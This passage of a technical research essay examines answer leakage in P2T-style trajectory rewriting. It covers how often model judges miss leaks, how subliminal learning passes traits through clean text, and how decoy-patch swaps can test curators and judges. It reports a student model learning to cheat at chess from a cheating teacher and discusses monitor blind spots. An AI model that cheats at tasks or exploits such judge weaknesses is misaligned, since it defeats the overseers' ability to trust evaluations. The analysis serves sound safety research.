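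The graph also contains the answer. The moto graph has a single edit node, whose action is the whole fix. It is unclear whether P2T ever gives the curator such a node. If it does, only the two checks can keep the patch out of the training text. The name check ignores numbers with fewer than three digits. If a fix changed a timeout from 30 to 45 seconds, the curator could copy the 45 without failing that check, and only the judge could catch the leak.

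*From Patches to Trajectories* describes the correctness of its critics on any particular task as "empirical rather than formal", and leaves a certificate that doesn't depend on a model as an open problem.

### How many leaks would remain

A calculation with assumed rates shows how a good critic can still leave many leaks. Suppose that each finished trajectory contains 12 rewritten steps, the most that a 60-step trajectory can hold. Suppose also that 5% of the curator's proposals leak, that the checks catch 90% of those, and that they never reject a good step. With leak rate $\ell=0.05$ and miss rate $m=0.10$, the share of accepted steps that leak is

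$$q=\frac{\ell m}{\ell m+(1-\ell)}=\frac{0.005}{0.955}\approx 0.0052.$$

The probability that a trajectory contains at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^{12}\approx 0.061.$$

About 110 of 1,800 trajectories, or roughly one in sixteen, would therefore keep a leak and train the student on something it shouldn't learn. Without the checks, the figure would be about 830. The checks would thus remove most of the leaks, which fits the large effect in P2T's experiment.

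The checks would have to catch about 99.9% of leaks for us to expect no more than one leaky trajectory in the whole dataset. Even if a critic caught every leak in testing, the test would have to include about 3,400 known leaks to show, with 95% confidence, that the critic's miss rate was low enough.

The calculation assumes that misses are independent, which they probably aren't. If the judge consistently misses one kind of leak, for example because it accepts any confident claim about a configuration file, the leaks may fall in fewer trajectories. They would also resemble each other, so the student would train on many examples of the same bad habit.

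### Measured error rates of model judges

No study seems to have measured how often a judge catches ungrounded leaps in coding trajectories written with a reference patch. Results from related tasks give a rough idea, but they depend heavily on how explicit the leak is.

Judges do well when they have a list of protected items and the agent states one openly. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that a judge of privacy leaks agreed with human readers on 92% of 50 tasks, and it attributes this partly to clear rules about what was private. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested a judge that looked for information from after a cutoff date, and the judge's ratings matched people's on 76% of documents. For the most direct leaks, its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed leaks and false alarms, was 0.82. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility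 of Reasoning Models* (2026), detectors that looked for the final answer in reasoning text had F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.82.

Agreement between a judge and human readers can fall sharply when the judge has to decide what a reader could infer. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026) reports that one privacy judge agreed with human readers on about 75% of selected cases, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For a second judge, which assessed whether someone could infer the hidden item, kappa was only about a sixth as high. Spotting an ungrounded leap is closer to this harder task.

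Mohammadi's experiment included a fault that resembles an ungrounded claim, in which the agent's reply promised something that no earlier step supported. The judge that read every step was perfect on four other fault types, but it caught only 9 of 50 unsupported promises. It flagged one promise all eight times and the other three only once in 42 cases combined. A majority vote over three runs of the judge didn't help. A smaller model flagged every unsupported promise, but it also flagged every correct run.

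For *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had people label 693 agent trajectories in which a mistake might have led to a wrong answer. GPT-5 recognised 73% of the faulty ones, but the best of 13 models identified the step responsible only 41% of the time. GPT-5's accuracy at finding that step fell from 40% in trajectories of up to five steps to 24% in those of eleven or more, and coding trajectories are often much longer. These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because Liu and colleagues removed cases on which four models fully agreed. They also predate the strongest current models.

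The table repeats the earlier calculation with some of these catch rates. The rates come from different tasks, so the results show only how sensitive the outcome is to the catch rate.

| Leaky steps caught | Trajectories that keep a leak | Number out of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 827 |
| 18%, as for invented promises | 40% | 716 |
| 73%, as for GPT-5 on faulty trajectories | 16% | 280 |
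| 90%, as assumed above | 6% | 110 |
| 99.9% | 0.06% | 1 |

A trainer can't simply reuse a catch rate from another study. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. The rate also depends on what counts as a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) instructs its leak judge to flag a hint only if it states the final answer, and to pass hints that describe a method. That judge would probably pass a hint to compare the neighbouring function.

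Statistical methods can guarantee limits on some of a judge's errors. *E-valuator* (2025), for example, limits how often a verifier wrongly flags a successful trajectory. For leakage, the trainer would need a limit on the opposite error, accepting a step that leaks the answer, and estimating how often that happens requires examples of known leaks.

### Traits that pass through clean text

Even a judge that understood every sentence might miss something, because text can affect a student model in ways unrelated to its meaning. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite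 more often than it had before fine-tuning.

The effect also occurs with code and written reasoning, and it can transfer skills and behaviors as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a student on those answers raised its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 44%, and to 60% with a different training setup. Answers from a teacher that hadn't been trained to count letters had no such effect. In another experiment, they trained a student only on numbers produced by a teacher that cheated at a chess task. The student then tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% before.

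This probably matters little for P2T, because the effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model, and P2T's teachers and students don't. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the usual case, the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in a fixed direction, and the student learns a similar shift. Different models represent ideas differently, so the same shift usually means little in another model. In the paper's experiments, instructions that don't act like a fixed shift didn't transfer.

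P2T also updates all the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning disappeared when all the weights were updated and appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student was tested with different instructions from those used in training.

But neither condition rules the effect out. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) found transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though it was usually much weaker. They also found transfer in a small model when they updated all the weights.

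A reference patch is also unlikely to transfer this way, because each patch affects only one task, while an animal preference affects all the teacher's output in the same direction. Something that all guided steps share, such as the confidence of a writer who already has the answer, is more likely to transfer. This is an inference, since none of these studies used patches. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the transfer can also be imprecise. Students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats.

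On-policy self-distillation is more exposed because its teacher and student usually share the same starting weights and the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities, both of which favour transfer. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, one skill, predicting the output of a small random network, transferred only when the student learned from probabilities rather than sampled text. Tang and colleagues tested an arrangement very close to self-distillation, in which students wrote their own text and a teacher with an animal preference scored it. The preference transferred even though they had removed text that mentioned the animal, so inspecting the student's text for leaks would have found nothing. Excluding animal names from the scores greatly reduced the transfer but didn't eliminate it when both models had the same starting weights.

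### What the pipeline can guarantee

Since a critic can't certify independence by reading, a guarantee has to come from how the pipeline produces each step. Some of this is easy to enforce with a program, which can keep the patch, the tests and the graph out of the blinded agent's prompts and save all the prompts for others to check. The program can also withhold any plan or edit node from the curator, which would leave the agent to derive the fix from facts about the old code.

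The harder problem is the steps that the curator writes, which the limit on leakage through selection doesn't cover. One solution is for the curator to choose a step instead of writing it. The blinded agent would propose $K$ next steps from the same prefix, and the curator would pick one with full knowledge of the graph. If $\pi(y\mid h)$ is the probability that the blinded agent writes step $y$ after prefix $h$, then

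$$\Pr(y\text{ is chosen}\mid h,p)\;\le\;K\,\pi(y\mid h),$$

whatever the patch $p$ contains. With eight proposals, a step that the blinded agent would write once in a thousand tries can appear at most 0.8% of the time. A curator that writes freely could produce it every time. Each choice also reveals at most three bits about the patch.

This guarantee needs no judge, but it assumes a clean sandbox and an agent that doesn't remember the fix. It limits only how much the patch can influence a step, so an agent that often makes unsupported claims will still make them. The method would probably also lose some hard tasks. In SWE-Trail, which also picked among eight proposals, the agent often failed to propose the action it needed.

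A compromise is to let the curator write but reject any action whose probability under the blinded agent is too low. *From Patches to Trajectories* mentions a "surprisal trust region" in its conclusion, which suggests a rule of this kind, but its description of the method doesn't include one. If every permitted action has a probability of at least $2^{-b}$ under the blinded agent, the choice of action reveals at most $b$ bits. The same rule works poorly for a paragraph of reasoning, because any particular paragraph is extremely improbable.

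### Swapping in a decoy patch

The wrong-patch experiment proposed earlier would show whether the correct patch improves the student. A similar swap can test for leaks directly. For each task, a trainer would prepare a decoy patch, such as a plausible fix that fails the tests, and build one graph from the real patch and another from the decoy. The curator would then rewrite the same step of the same attempt twice, once with each graph.

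A separate model would read the attempt, one of the rewritten steps, and both patches in random order, then guess which patch was used to write the step. If the steps were independent of the patch, it would be right half the time on average. This holds even if the decoy is less plausible than the real patch, because a bias toward the real one would help on half the steps and hurt equally on the other half. An accuracy of 80% would show that the steps carry at least 0.28 bits of information about which patch was used, out of a possible one bit. About 150 steps would usually be enough to detect an accuracy of 60%.

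P2T should fail this version, because its curator is supposed to point the agent toward relevant facts. A second version would keep the curator's target fact the same and change only the rest of its input. Any difference between the steps would then come from information the curator didn't need. An accuracy near 50% would be reassuring but not conclusive, since a better reader might still find a difference.

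The same swap can test the claim judge, using pairs like Mohammadi's, which match each faulty run with a correct one. In the invoice example, one step would blame `load_settings`, which the real patch changes, and its twin would blame `format_date`, which a decoy might change. The agent has read neither function, so the judge should reject both claims. If the judge accepted 20 of the true diagnoses and only 5 of the false ones over 100 such pairs, its verdicts would depend partly on whether a claim is true, perhaps because the model has memorized the fix. It would then be most lenient toward the claims that match the patch.
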